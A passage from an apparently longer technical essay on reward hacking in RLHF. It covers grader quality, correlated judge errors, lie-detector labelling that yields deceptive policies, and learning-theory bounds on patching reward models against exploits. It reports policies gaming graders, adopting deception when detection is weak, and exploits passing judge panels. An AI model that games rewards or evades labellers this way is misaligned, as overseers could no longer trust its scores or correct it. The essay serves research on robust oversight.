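A better labeller applies a rubric more accurately but cannot supply criteria that the rubric lacks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared weak and strong AI graders on medical and science questions. Gupta and Joshi report that with a weak medical grader, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers had not really met grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong grader showed no such trend, but factual correctness and conciseness still got worse under strong graders.

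Another option is to give human labellers an AI assistant. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant that pointed reviewers to relevant passages in debt cases raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and reduced errors on one legal requirement by 62%.

Assistance is less useful when the assistant is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared two kinds of assistance across a range of tasks. Average accuracy was 62.5% without assistance, 61.7% with one kind and 64.5% with the other. On questions that the AI model itself got wrong, people's accuracy was about 36% without assistance and about 21% with it. These are comparisons between groups, not a controlled test of assistance, but they suggest that labellers can adopt the assistant's mistakes. If the assistant resembles the reward model, labellers may then miss the errors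 that patching needs them to catch.

There may also be a minimum useful detection rate. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), policies trained with one common algorithm became mostly deceptive when the detector used in labelling caught fewer than about 70% of lies.

Zhou got a much larger gain by changing the order of the judge's work. A judge told to recompute the solution while looking at the policy's answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but it accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first. When the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and its verdicts served as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This approach requires a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, writing its own answer first made the smallest judge worse, because most of its solutions were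 wrong.

### Checking outcomes later

Labellers can also wait to judge an answer until its consequences are known. For example, an invented source may look convincing until somebody tries to find it. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the consequences, so that labellers can judge with hindsight without waiting long.

Even occasional checks of real outcomes can help, because they can reveal failures the labeller would never notice. If a perfect check covered a random tenth of the answers each round, the five undetectable failures in the worked example would fall to about three after five rounds.

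That may be too slow if a policy is already exploiting them. In the arithmetic experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using a perfect checker at every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse took a perfect check at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. Choosing what to check can reduce the number of checks needed. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which true labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when researchers targeted specific problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

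### Labellers with different blind spots

A second labeller helps most when the two miss different failures. Suppose the second one notices 95% of the subtle failures and 20% of the obvious ones. If their misses are independent and one objection is enough to trigger a patch, 4% of each kind survives a round. The number of failures drops from 100 to 4, and the subtle share stays at 10%. A second labeller who misses the same failures as the first would leave 12.5. But accepting either labeller's objection nearly doubles wrong rejections, from 5% to 9.75% if those errors are independent too.

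Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, measured a gain of this kind by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He did not measure false alarms, which pooling would probably increase.

AI judges often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Using models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar mistakes, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from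 different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Mistakes also become more alike as models improve, according to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025).

Adv-RM's labels miss shared errors because they rely on disagreement, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the same limit in evaluator ensembles generally. Training against a panel can make shared errors more common. When Zhou rewarded a policy only for answers that judges from three model families all accepted, the share of its wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%. A larger judge not used in training also accepted more of the wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%. Adding another judge of the same kind would probably not have prevented this. A different kind of check, such as running the code or looking up the source, has a better chance.

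## Conditions under which the loop must end

If the labeller's verdicts are always right, results from learning theory can guarantee that the patching loop ends and give an upper bound on the number of patches. That bound may be a few dozen or more than anyone could ever make, depending mainly on how much each correction reveals about unchecked answers.

Angluin's 1988 model of learning from equivalence queries is an abstract version of the loop. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) applies it to systems such as language models, which developers revise after users flag bad responses. In each round, the learner proposes a rule from some class $H$. The environment either accepts the rule or returns a counterexample, which is an input the rule gets wrong, along with the correct verdict. The learner uses the counterexample to update and propose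 another rule. In the patching loop, the rule is the reward model, the counterexample is an exploit, and the environment is the attacker together with the labeller. The theory is simplest for yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether an answer deserves a high score or whether one answer is better than another.

### Halving the candidates

Suppose $H$ is a finite list of candidate scorers, one of which is right about every answer. The learner judges each answer by a majority vote of the candidates that fit all the corrections so far. If the vote is wrong, at least half of those candidates were wrong too, and the correction eliminates them. After $m$ errors, at most $|H|/2^m$ candidates remain. No correction eliminates the right one, so

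$$1 \le \frac{|H|}{2^m}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad m \le \log_2 |H|.$$

For example, 30 scoring rules that can each be on or off give $2^{30}$ candidates, or about a billion, and the learner needs at most 30 patches to find the right one. This limit doesn't depend on the number of possible answers or the order in which the attacker finds the errors.

The bound is much less useful for a real reward model. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has up to $2^{128\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so the limit is 128 billion patches. At Adv-RM's rate of about 1,000 patches a round, reaching that limit would take about 128 million rounds.

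Nobody could poll that many candidates anyway, and the result of the vote might not be a usable reward model. Braverman and colleagues give the example of learning a ranking. Suppose three candidates remain, which rank three answers as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. The majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can produce.

In practice, developers train a single reward model that fits the patches, which can take far more patches than a majority vote. Each error eliminates at least the candidate that made it, so this learner makes at most $|H| - 1$ errors, but it may make that many. Suppose each of the $2^{30}$ candidates approves exactly one answer, a different one for each candidate. The learner proposes the candidate that approves answer 1, and the attacher returns answer 1 as an exploit. Each patch moves the exploit to another answer, possibly for more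 than a billion patches, even though the loop is certain to end. A majority vote would start by rejecting every answer, so its first error would be to reject the one good answer, and correcting that error would identify the right candidate.

The number of patches also depends heavily on the kind of counterexample the attacker returns. Each wrong proposal in this example approves a bad answer and rejects the good one. As Braverman and colleagues point out, an attacker that returned one of these two errors at random would reveal the good answer half the time, and the loop would take about two patches on average. An attacker that looks only for overrated answers never reveals the good answer. This is a reason to search for underrated answers too, as REFORM does.

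### The best possible learner

The halving bound can be too high. In the last example it allows 30 errors, but the majority vote makes only one. The exact number of errors the best learner makes in the worst case is called the Littlestone dimension.

A binary tree can represent the attacker's questions. Each node is an answer to judge, and its two branches are the verdicts "good" and "bad". A tree is valid if, for every path from top to bottom, some candidate agrees with all the verdicts along it. The Littlestone dimension $d$ is the depth of the deepest valid tree.

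An attacker can force $d$ errors by working down this tree and contradicting the learner at every node, because some candidate always fits the labels given so far. The learner can also limit its errors to $d$. For each new answer, it divides the remaining candidates into those that label the answer "good" and those that label it "bad", then predicts the label of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. If the remaining candidates have dimension $k$, the two groups can't both have dimension $k$, because joining their trees under this answer would make a valid tree of depth $k+1$. Every error therefore lowers the dimension of the remaining candidates by at least one.

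Suppose the right scorer rejects answers above some length, and there are 1,024 possible cutoffs. The Littlestone dimension is 10, and the best strategy is to keep testing the middle of the remaining range. If the cutoff can be any real number, the dimension is infinite, because the attacker can always ask about a point inside the remaining range. *Bounds in Query Learning* (2019) shows that no finite number of rounds is enough for a class with infinite dimension, even if the learner may propose any rule. Computers store numbers with limited precision, which makes the dimension finite, so a 16-bit cutoff allows at most 16 errors.

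Braverman and colleagues prove that a learner that may propose only members of a finite class can also finish in an average number of rounds proportional to $d$. But the proof requires an attacker that treats the proposal and the truth interchangeably, such as one that picks among the errors at random. An attacker that searches only for overrated answers doesn't meet this condition.

### Linear reward models

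The perceptron, a learning algorithm from 1958, gives a bound on the number of patches for a linear reward model that doesn't depend on the number of candidates or features. Let $z$ be the features of the better answer minus those of the exploit. The model with weights $w$ ranks the pair wrongly if $w \cdot z \le 0$, and the perceptron then adds $z$ to $w$.

Suppose no difference $z$ is longer than $R$, and some weight vector $u$ of length 1 ranks every pair correctly by a margin of at least $\gamma$, so that $u \cdot z \ge \gamma$. Starting from zero weights, each patch raises $u \cdot w$ by at least $\gamma$, so after $M$ patches it is at least $M\gamma$. Each patch also raises the squared length of $w$ by at most $R^2$, because the perceptron updates only when $w \cdot z$ is zero or negative. The length of $w$ is therefore at most $R\sqrt{M}$. Since $u \cdot w$ cannot exceed the length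 of $w$,

$$M\gamma \le R\sqrt{M}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad M \le \left(\frac{R}{\gamma}\right)^2.$$

*Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) surveys results of this kind. In the earlier linear example with padding and bullet points, the honest answer scores 1.5 points higher on substance than either exploit, and the longer of the two difference vectors has length 7.16, so the perceptron would need at most 22 patches on those pairs.

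Subtler exploits raise the limit sharply. If the padded exploit had only 0.1 points less substance than the honest answer, the limit based on substance would be about 4,900 patches. Developers can keep the limit lower by ignoring exploits that are only slightly worse than honest answers. The exact figures apply only to the perceptron update, because retraining a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss changes the weights by different amounts.

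### Searching for the highest score

Attackers in patching loops look for high-scoring answers, so average accuracy is a poor guide to how many errors they will find. *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) gives an example much like the one in which each candidate approves a single answer. With $n$ answers, a scorer that rejects everything is wrong about only one, so it does well on a random sample. But finding the good answer may require trying nearly all of them.

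Their measure, the eluder dimension, takes its name from a politician who tries to elude reporters. Everything she tells them must be new, and the question is how long she can continue before they can work out her position. Formally, an answer $a$ is $\varepsilon$-independent of earlier answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ if the class contains two scorers $f$ and $g$ such that

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(a_i) - g(a_i)\big)^2} \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{but}\qquad f(a) - g(a) > \varepsilon.$$

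An answer is independent of earlier ones if two scorers can nearly agree on all the earlier answers and still disagree on this one. The $\varepsilon$-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every answer is independent of the ones before it, at some fixed tolerance of at least $\varepsilon$.

Suppose every patch supplies the exact gold reward, and the retrained reward model fits all the patches exactly. The search then returns the answer with the highest score. Either that score is within $\varepsilon$ of the gold reward, or the answer is a new exploit. If it is an exploit, the reward model and the gold reward agree on all the earlier exploits but differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on this one. The exploits therefore form a sequence of the kind in the definition, so their number cannot exceed the eluder dimension. Unlike the halving bound, this bound holds for any reward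 model that fits the patches, with no vote among candidates.

With noisy scores, the fit is only approximate. If the reward model and the gold reward each stay within a total squared distance $\beta$ of the best fit to the data, the limit grows by a factor of $4\beta/\varepsilon^2 + 1$, according to Russo and Van Roy's result. This factor is 17 when $\beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

Even without exploits, the loop can end with the best answer underrated, because the search never checks low-scoring answers. Wen and Van Roy (2013), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization*, avoid this with optimistic scoring, which ordinary reward models do not use. Each answer gets the highest score that any remaining candidate function gives it, so if the top answer deserves its score, no other answer can be better. Wen and Van Roy prove that if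 the system has no noise and the class of candidates contains the true function, the number of episodes in which their learner acts suboptimally is at most the eluder dimension of the class.

For linear scorers with $d$ features, the eluder dimension is of order $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$. If the fit is exact, the model has no error left in the directions that earlier patches covered, so a new exploit must point in a direction linearly independent of them. This can happen at most $d$ times, which explains the factor $d$. The logarithm allows for patches that fit approximately.

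The explicit formula in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) gives a limit of about 138,000 patches for 4,096 features, with weight and feature vectors no longer than 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The limit is 4,096 if everything fits exactly. Comparisons determine scores only up to a constant, but *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) shows that this adds only one dimension for linear scorers. These figures would apply to a reward model if only its last layer changed. Retraining usually changes the earlier layers too, and the model is then no longer linear in fixed features.

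### Simple neural networks

The limit can become enormous with a single artificial neuron. A common type, the ReLU, computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and outputs zero if the result is negative. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, proved that the eluder dimension of this class is at least

$$\left(\frac{R}{4\varepsilon}\right)^{d/2},$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $R$ limits the size of the weights. With 20 inputs, $R = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 10 billion. The formula for linear scorers gives a limit of about 940 for the same values.

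The proof uses many well-separated points on a sphere. Each point has a neuron that responds there and outputs zero at all the other points. If the true score is zero everywhere, a patch at one point rules out one neuron and leaves the rest as plausible as before. The number of points that fit on the sphere grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, independently found that the eluder dimension of such networks has no polynomial bound. They also proved that optimistic learners can need exponentially many samples even when the true function is linear. A flexible network can therefore make learning slow even if human preferences are simple.

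However, a learner can still be fast when the eluder dimension is high. In the sphere example, a learner that started with the all-zero scorer would make no errors. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls the measure overly pessimistic for single-neuron models, because a different algorithm can do better. But Dong and colleagues prove that for one-layer networks, finding the best action can take exponentially many samples whatever the algorithm. Eliminating exploits is a different problem and is easier in one sense. A scorer that rates everything equally low has no exploits, although it is useless for training a policy.

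One proposal is to settle for a local maximum, an answer that no small change can improve. The proposed algorithm finds one using a number of samples that depends on the complexity of the reward class, not on the number of dimensions in which answers can vary. Policy training also proceeds by small changes from a starting model. The theorem behind the algorithm doesn't cover RLHF, but patching could plausibly make the region around a policy safe long before the reward model is accurate everywhere.

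Nonlinear scorers can also be easy to patch. For example, a scorer might check whether an answer has an odd number of features from some unknown list. With 20 features to choose from, there are about a million possible lists, but Li and colleagues show that any learner that fits the patches makes at most 20 errors.

### Learning from an attacker alone

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies a setting closer to real patching, in which the learner doesn't know what changes an attacker can make. Each labelled example comes with a hidden set of variants that should all receive the same label. In a reward model, these might be all the ways to pad or reword a bad answer without improving it. A perfect attacker takes a classifier and a labelled example, and returns a variant that the classifier gets wrong or certifies that there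 is none.

Their simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, works as follows.

1. Send the current classifier and each training example to the attacker.
2. If the attacker returns a variant, add it to the training data with the original label and update the classifier.
3. Repeat until a complete pass through the examples finds no errors.

Every variant the attacker returns is an error, so a learner that uses the Littlestone strategy updates at most $d$ times. With $m$ training examples, this takes about $md$ queries. With 10,000 examples and a dimension of 30, it would take about 300,000 queries, at most 30 of which return an error.

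The final classifier is right on every variant of every training example. It also does well on new examples. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the share of new examples that have any misclassified variant is at most $\varepsilon$, provided the number of training examples is of order

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

This is stronger than a low attack success rate because it covers every variant in the hidden sets. Montasser and colleagues also show that a finite Littlestone dimension is necessary. For cutoffs, any algorithm needs queries in proportion to the dimension, even if it knows the distribution of ordinary examples exactly. A second algorithm can need far fewer training examples, but the upper bound on its queries is exponentially larger.

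Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that perfect attackers are generally infeasible to build. With an imperfect attacker, at most $d$ attacks can succeed if the learner updates after each success, even if the attacker changes its methods over time. A developer who keeps monitoring and patching a deployed system can therefore rely on this limit without knowing how good the attackers are.

The guarantee is weaker if the developer freezes the classifier before release. In Montasser and colleagues' method, the developer keeps patching until one version survives enough attacks in a row. With a dimension of 30, a simple calculation shows that 643 consecutive failed attacks give 95% confidence that the same attacker will succeed less than 1% of the time. For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues evaluated attacks on 128 prompts. But even thousands of failed attacks would support a claim only about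 that attacker. Montasser and colleagues warn that a stronger attacker might succeed much more often, as new attacks did against Zhao and colleagues' patched judge.

### What the guarantees assume

All the bounds require the learner to keep every correction, since a learner that forgets can repeat the same error indefinitely. They also depend on four assumptions about the problem, which fail in different ways.

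1. The right scorer is in the class. If it isn't, the corrections eventually eliminate every candidate, and a learner that must fit them all has nothing left to propose. A more forgiving learner can reduce a candidate's voting weight after each error instead of eliminating it. With a perfect attacker, Montasser and colleagues prove that such a learner's error rate is at most about twice that of the best candidate. If the best available scorer fails on 5% of examples, the guarantee is about 10%. The attacker may go on finding errors forever.

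2. The labels are right. In the halving procedure, a single wrong label eliminates the right scorer. The perceptron copes better. *Online Learning with Pairwise Loss Functions* (2013) gives a bound of $\big((R + \sqrt{\gamma D})/\gamma\big)^2$, where $D$ adds up how far the labels fall short of the margin $\gamma$. In the padding example, ten wrong labels on pairs with a margin of exactly 1.5 would raise the limit from 22 patches to 85. But if the labeller keeps making occasional mistakes, the loop never settles, because even a perfect scorer will sometimes receive a wrong patch. Systematic mistakes instead lead the loop to the labeller's judgment.

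3. The attacker finds an error whenever one exists. If it doesn't, the limit on the number of patches still holds, but the end of the loop no longer means that the scorer is right. This is the assumption that matters most for Adv-RM's stopping rule.

4. The target stays fixed. The policy can change as much as it likes, because it only affects which errors turn up. The standard for judging answers is what has to stay the same. Even this can change a little, since Braverman and colleagues' bound allows the target to move as long as it agrees with every past counterexample. If new guidelines contradict old patches, the learner has to discard those patches and may have to start again. With a billion candidates and four such changes, the limit rises from 30 patches to 150.

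Labels can also be correct but incomplete, as when a user flags a score as wrong without giving the right one. Braverman and colleagues show that, with $k$ possible scores, this missing information can multiply the number of rounds by a factor of order $k \log k$. For a ten-point scale, the factor is about 23, ignoring constants.

### Unrelated exploits

The bounds can be small because one correction can eliminate many wrong candidates at once. A billion candidates, for example, need at most 30 patches. But if there are $N$ suspicious answers and the verdict on one reveals nothing about the others, every combination of verdicts is possible, so there are $2^N$ candidates and the halving bound is $N$. No learner can guarantee fewer errors, because the attacker can go through the answers one at a time and contradict the learner on each. A billion unrelated exploits can therefore require a billion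 patches.

| Class of scorers | Most errors, best learner | Most errors, any learner that fits the patches |
|---|---|---|
| Each approves one of $2^{30}$ answers | 1 | About 1.07 billion |
| 1,024 possible length cutoffs | 10 | 1,023 |
| Odd or even count over a list drawn from 20 features | 20 | 20 |
| Every combination of verdicts on $N$ answers | $N$ | $N$ |

A better choice of scorer makes the loop much shorter in the first two rows but makes no difference in the last. A developer could eliminate every exploit by rejecting all $N$ answers from the start, but this would also reject any good ones.

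For yes-or-no scorers, Li and colleagues prove that the last column is finite exactly when two patterns of error both have limited length. In the first, isolated errors, a scorer can be wrong about any one answer while being right about all the rest. In the second, a creeping cutoff, each patch moves the boundary just far enough to correct the last exploit and leaves the next one just inside it. If exploits get slightly shorter or slightly less flattering each round, the developer may be dealing with a creeping cutoff and could skip many rounds by testing the middle of the range, a shortcut that doesn't exist for isolated errors.

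Real exploits probably fall between these extremes. Beigi and colleagues' auditor, for example, transferred well between some kinds of exploit but not others. If exploits form separate families, the total bound is the sum of the families' halving bounds. A thousand unrelated families with a billion candidate scorers each would need at most 30,000 patches, which is feasible, but a billion such families would need up to 30 billion.

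## Why alternating retraining can cycle

The bounds on the number of patches assume that some reward model in the class is right about every answer and that the learner keeps every correction. If either assumption fails, the loop may never end, even with perfect labels and a perfect attacker. It can return to a reward model from several rounds earlier and reopen exploits it had closed.

Alternating retraining can be modeled as a zero-sum game between the attacker and the reward model, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker picks the exploit that works best against the current reward model, and retraining picks the reward model that does best on the exploits in its data. Each choice is a best response to the other side's last one. The loop can settle only at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, and some games have no such pair.

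### Two exploits and one guard

Suppose the attacker has two exploits, padding and bullet points, and the reward model is too small to guard against both. An attack succeeds only if it uses the unguarded exploit. This is the game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Whatever the two sides choose, one of them would do better by switching.

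Suppose the developers start with three padded exploits. In the table, the attacker always uses the exploit that the current reward model doesn't guard against, and the developers add that exploit to the training data. If the data are evenly split, the reward model guards against the most recent exploit.

| Round | Guard, trained on the latest exploit only | All exploits so far (padded, bulleted) | Guard, trained on all of them |
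|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Padding | 3, 0 | Padding |
| 2 | Bullets | 3, 1 | Padding |
| 3 | Padding | 3, 2 | Padding |
| 4 | Bullets | 3, 3 | Bullets |
| 5 | Padding | 4, 3 | Padding |
| 6 | Bullets | 4, 4 | Bullets |

A reward model retrained only on the latest exploit alternates forever between guarding against padding and guarding against bullets. Each patch looks like a success because the exploit it targets always fails when replayed, but a new attack always works. A model retrained on all past exploits is steadier at first, but then it alternates too. Only the average over rounds settles. After 100 rounds, the data contain 52 padded exploits and 51 bulleted ones, and the reward model has guarded against each for about half the rounds.

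The even split is the equilibrium of matching pennies when players may choose at random. Both columns reach it here only because the two exploits do equal harm. If padding lowers gold reward by 3 points and bullets lower it by 1, the equilibrium is to guard against padding three-quarters of the time. Training on the latest exploit still guards against each exploit in half the rounds, and a new attack lowers gold reward by 2 points on average. Training on all the exploits, weighted by their harm, guards against padding in three-quarters of the rounds, and the average loss falls to 1.5 points. Keeping old data therefore leads to the equilibrium proportions, but every new attack still succeeds.

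### When one reward model is not enough

The average over rounds can be stable even though each reward model in the series still has an open exploit. To benefit from the average, the developers have to keep both kinds of reward model and pick one at random after the attacker has committed to an exploit. If they pick each kind with the right probability, they lose 0.75 points on average to either exploit, half of what they would lose with the newest reward model alone.

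*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that something similar happens to classifiers. The attacker can move each input a short distance but incurs a small penalty for moving it. It therefore moves only inputs near the decision boundary, where the move can change the predicted label. The attack pushes positive examples in the strip just inside the positive side over the boundary, so only negative ones remain there. The best retrained classifier labels the strip negative, and the old attack is no longer the best one. Pinot and colleagues show that this always happens, so no fixed classifier and fixed attack form an equilibrium.

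Some fixed classifiers are still much better than others, and one could choose the one whose worst case is least bad. But Pinot and colleagues also prove that a random mixture can beat any fixed classifier under attack. They build the mixture by finding the best attack on a classifier, training a second classifier on the attacked data, and using the second one for a small share of inputs. In their illustration, eight attacks succeed against the original classifier, seven after adversarial training, and an average of 6.5 against an even mixture. More attacks can succeed against the mixture, but most of them work only half the time.

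A 2020 experiment tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. An adversarially trained classifier kept 42% accuracy under attack, while a mixture that used a second classifier for a fifth of inputs kept 55%. On unaltered images, the mixture was 80% accurate and the single classifier 83%. The comparison is fair because the attacker knew the exact proportions of the mixture and optimized against the average.

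Earlier randomized defences had failed this kind of test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a defence that randomly resized and padded each image. An attack that optimized over the whole distribution of random choices got past it, although the defence's designers had dismissed attacking many choices at once as computationally impossible. Randomness gives lasting protection only if the attacks that work on one member of the mixture fail on the others, because attackers can eventually overcome a noisier search.

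For reward models, the timing of the random draw matters. If developers draw one reward model for a whole training run, the policy has thousands of steps to find that model's exploit. If they draw a new one for every answer, the policy learns from the average score, so the effect is about the same as averaging an ensemble. Suppose an honest answer scores 2 from both of two reward models, and each exploit scores 5 from the model vulnerable to it and 0 from the other. The exploit averages 2.5 and still wins. If the vulnerable model gave it only 3, it would average 1.5 and lose. Random choice limits an attack on a classifier because a verdict can only be right or wrong, but one reward model's score may be high enough to outweigh the other's low score.

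Taking the minimum of the two scores blocks both exploits in this example, but it may also carry over both models' mistakes about good answers. If the guard against padding rejects good long answers and the guard against bullets rejects good lists, the minimum rejects both. Randomizing or ensembling is needed only when no single reward model can block all the exploits without rejecting too many good answers. If a larger model could meet that standard, training it would be simpler.

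### Features that change sign every round

Alternation can also fail when a single robust model exists. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a linear classifier. Each feature $x_i$ averages $\mu_i$ in one class and $-\mu_i$ in the other, and the features are independent within each class. The attacker can shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon$. A feature is non-robust if $|\mu_i| \le \varepsilon$, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its link with the class. In a reward model, length might be such a feature, because longer answers are slightly better on average but a policy can make any answer long.

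In each round, the attacker makes the worst possible shift, and the developers train a new classifier on the shifted data alone. In one of the experiments, a feature averages $\mu = 0.01$ in the positive class, and the attacker can shift it by up to $\varepsilon = 0.02$. The classifier starts with a positive weight on the feature, so the attacker shifts the positive class down by 0.02, to an average of −0.01. Because the average is now negative, the retrained classifier gives the feature a negative weight or none. If the weight is negative, the attacker shifts the positive class up, to 0.03, and the next classifier makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that a non-zero weight on a non-robust feature never keeps its sign from one round to the next. If there are enough such features, the shift is more than twice their averages, and regularization is strong enough, the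 classifier keeps relying on them and never converges.

The length weight in the earlier linear example overshot in the same way, falling from 0.5 to −0.12 after one patch. If a policy then learned to write answers that were too short, the next patches would push the weight back up.

The game nevertheless has an equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives non-robust features zero weight. The equilibrium attack shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its average, so the feature carries no information about the class. The worst-case attack shifts the feature so far that it predicts the opposite class, so the next classifier can benefit from using it. This is a reason to prefer training data that make a spurious feature uninformative, as the tied pairs in RRM do, over data in which the feature always marks the bad answer.

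Balcan and colleagues also find the robust classifier directly, by building the attacker's response into the loss. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the worst shift has a known formula, and the loss on an example with label $y$ becomes

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,w\cdot x + \varepsilon \textstyle\sum_i |w_i|\big)$$

plus the usual regularization. Each unit of weight on the feature above gains 0.01 on average and costs 0.02, so the best weight is zero. The difference from alternation is that the developers now choose a classifier for the attack it will face, when before they chose it for the attack on its predecessor.

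In an experiment with 2,000 features, one robust feature agreed with the label 70% of the time and the others were weak and non-robust. Alternating training produced a classifier that got every ordinary example right and every attacked example wrong. The direct method scored about 70% on both ordinary and attacked examples, which is the most the robust feature allows.

In the same comparison on images of handwritten zeros and ones, accuracy under attack after ten rounds was around 80% with the direct method and 20% with alternation. The gap grew as the classifier was retrained more thoroughly in each round. With one gradient step per round, the two methods did about equally well, but a second step cut the alternating method's accuracy by 10% and a third by almost 20%. Small, frequent updates, such as Cooper's at every policy step, may therefore be safer than full retraining against each new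 attack.

These results cover linear classifiers, exact best responses and an attack with a known formula. Nobody has a formula for the best attack on a neural reward model, and Balcan and colleagues leave neural networks to future research. The training they study also discards old attacks every round, while most patching loops keep them.

It is unclear whether the reward-model game is more like Balcan and colleagues' game or Pinot and colleagues', which has no fixed equilibrium. In Balcan and colleagues' game, the attacker shifts inputs even when this doesn't change the classifier's decision. Pinot and colleagues penalize the attacker for shifting inputs, so it does so only when it gains. I think their game is the closer match because a KL penalty likewise penalizes a policy for moving away from its reference policy.

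### Keeping all past data

Training on everything collected so far is called follow-the-leader in online learning, because the learner always picks the model that would have done best on the past rounds. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) used this strategy to teach a policy to copy an expert. Its algorithm, DAgger, runs the current policy, asks the expert what to do in each situation the policy reached, adds those answers to the data and trains a new policy on the whole set.

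DAgger was designed for a problem close to the one in iterated RLHF. A policy trained only on an expert's good driving hasn't learned to recover from its own mistakes. In a kart-racing game, training on more expert laps didn't reduce how often the policy fell off the track. With DAgger, which collected about 1,000 examples in each round, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

To apply the idea to reward models, let $r_i$ be the reward model in round $i$ and let $\ell_i(r)$ be the loss of any reward model $r$ on labelled answers from the policy trained against $r_i$. A method has no regret if

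$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(r_i) \;-\; \min_{r}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(r) \;\le\; \rho_N, \qquad \rho_N \to 0.$$

The first term is the average loss of the reward models, each measured on its own policy's answers, which it did not see in training. The second is the average loss of the best single reward model, chosen after all the answers have been collected. If the difference approaches zero, at least one reward model in the series must do about as well on its own policy's answers as the best single one does on the whole collection. This guarantee is useful because a reward model's own policy is the policy most likely to exploit it.

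But follow-the-leader is not always a no-regret algorithm. In the matching-pennies table, the newest reward model loses every round, for an average loss of 1. A reward model that always guarded against padding would lose about half the time, so the average regret stays near one half however long the game runs. Ross and colleagues rule this out by assuming a strongly convex loss, one that curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction. The loss for choosing between two guards has no such curve, so a tiny change in the data can flip the choice.

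A reward model that can guard partially behaves much better. Suppose it puts a share $g$ of its effort into padding and $1-g$ into bullets, so that a padded exploit keeps a fraction $1-g$ of its undeserved score and a bulleted one keeps a fraction $g$. If a share $s$ of the data is padded, the squared error is

$$s(1-g)^2 + (1-s)g^2,$$

which is lowest at $g = s$. Starting from one padded exploit, and with the attacker choosing padding whenever the two are equally good, $g$ goes 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and settles at one half. Training on the latest exploit alone would still swing between 1 and 0. Here, keeping all the data makes the reward model itself converge, and not just its average over rounds.

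The reward model the loop converges to still gives each exploit half of its undeserved score, because the guarantee is relative to the best single reward model. If that model is poor, the loop is only guaranteed to do no worse. The guarantee also applies to some reward model in the series, or to one picked at random, but not necessarily to the last. Developers who want to use it have to save every reward model and test each on the policy trained against it, much as DAgger returns the policy that does best on validation data. Balcan and colleagues cite a result by Mertikopoulos and colleagues that even when both players use a well-known no-regret method, so that the guarantee holds, their choices can cycle without ever reaching equilibrium.

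The average loss can also be low despite an exploit that all of a policy's answers share, unless the data include comparisons with honest answers from other sources. With such comparisons, follow-the-leader is a good default, and keeping every past comparison gave the best results in Wolf and colleagues' simulation.

### How strongly the policy reacts

Iterated RLHF can cycle without a deliberate attacker, because each reward model changes the answers that its successor learns from. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this kind of feedback in general. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, for example, which raises the risk. They give a condition under which repeated retraining settles down, in terms of three quantities. (The letters are theirs, and $\beta$ here has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

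- Sensitivity, $\varepsilon$, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two reward models differ by a distance of 1 in their parameters, the labelled comparisons from their policies differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the average distance one would have to shift the data to turn one set into the other.
- Smoothness, $\beta$, limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the reward model's parameters or the comparisons change.
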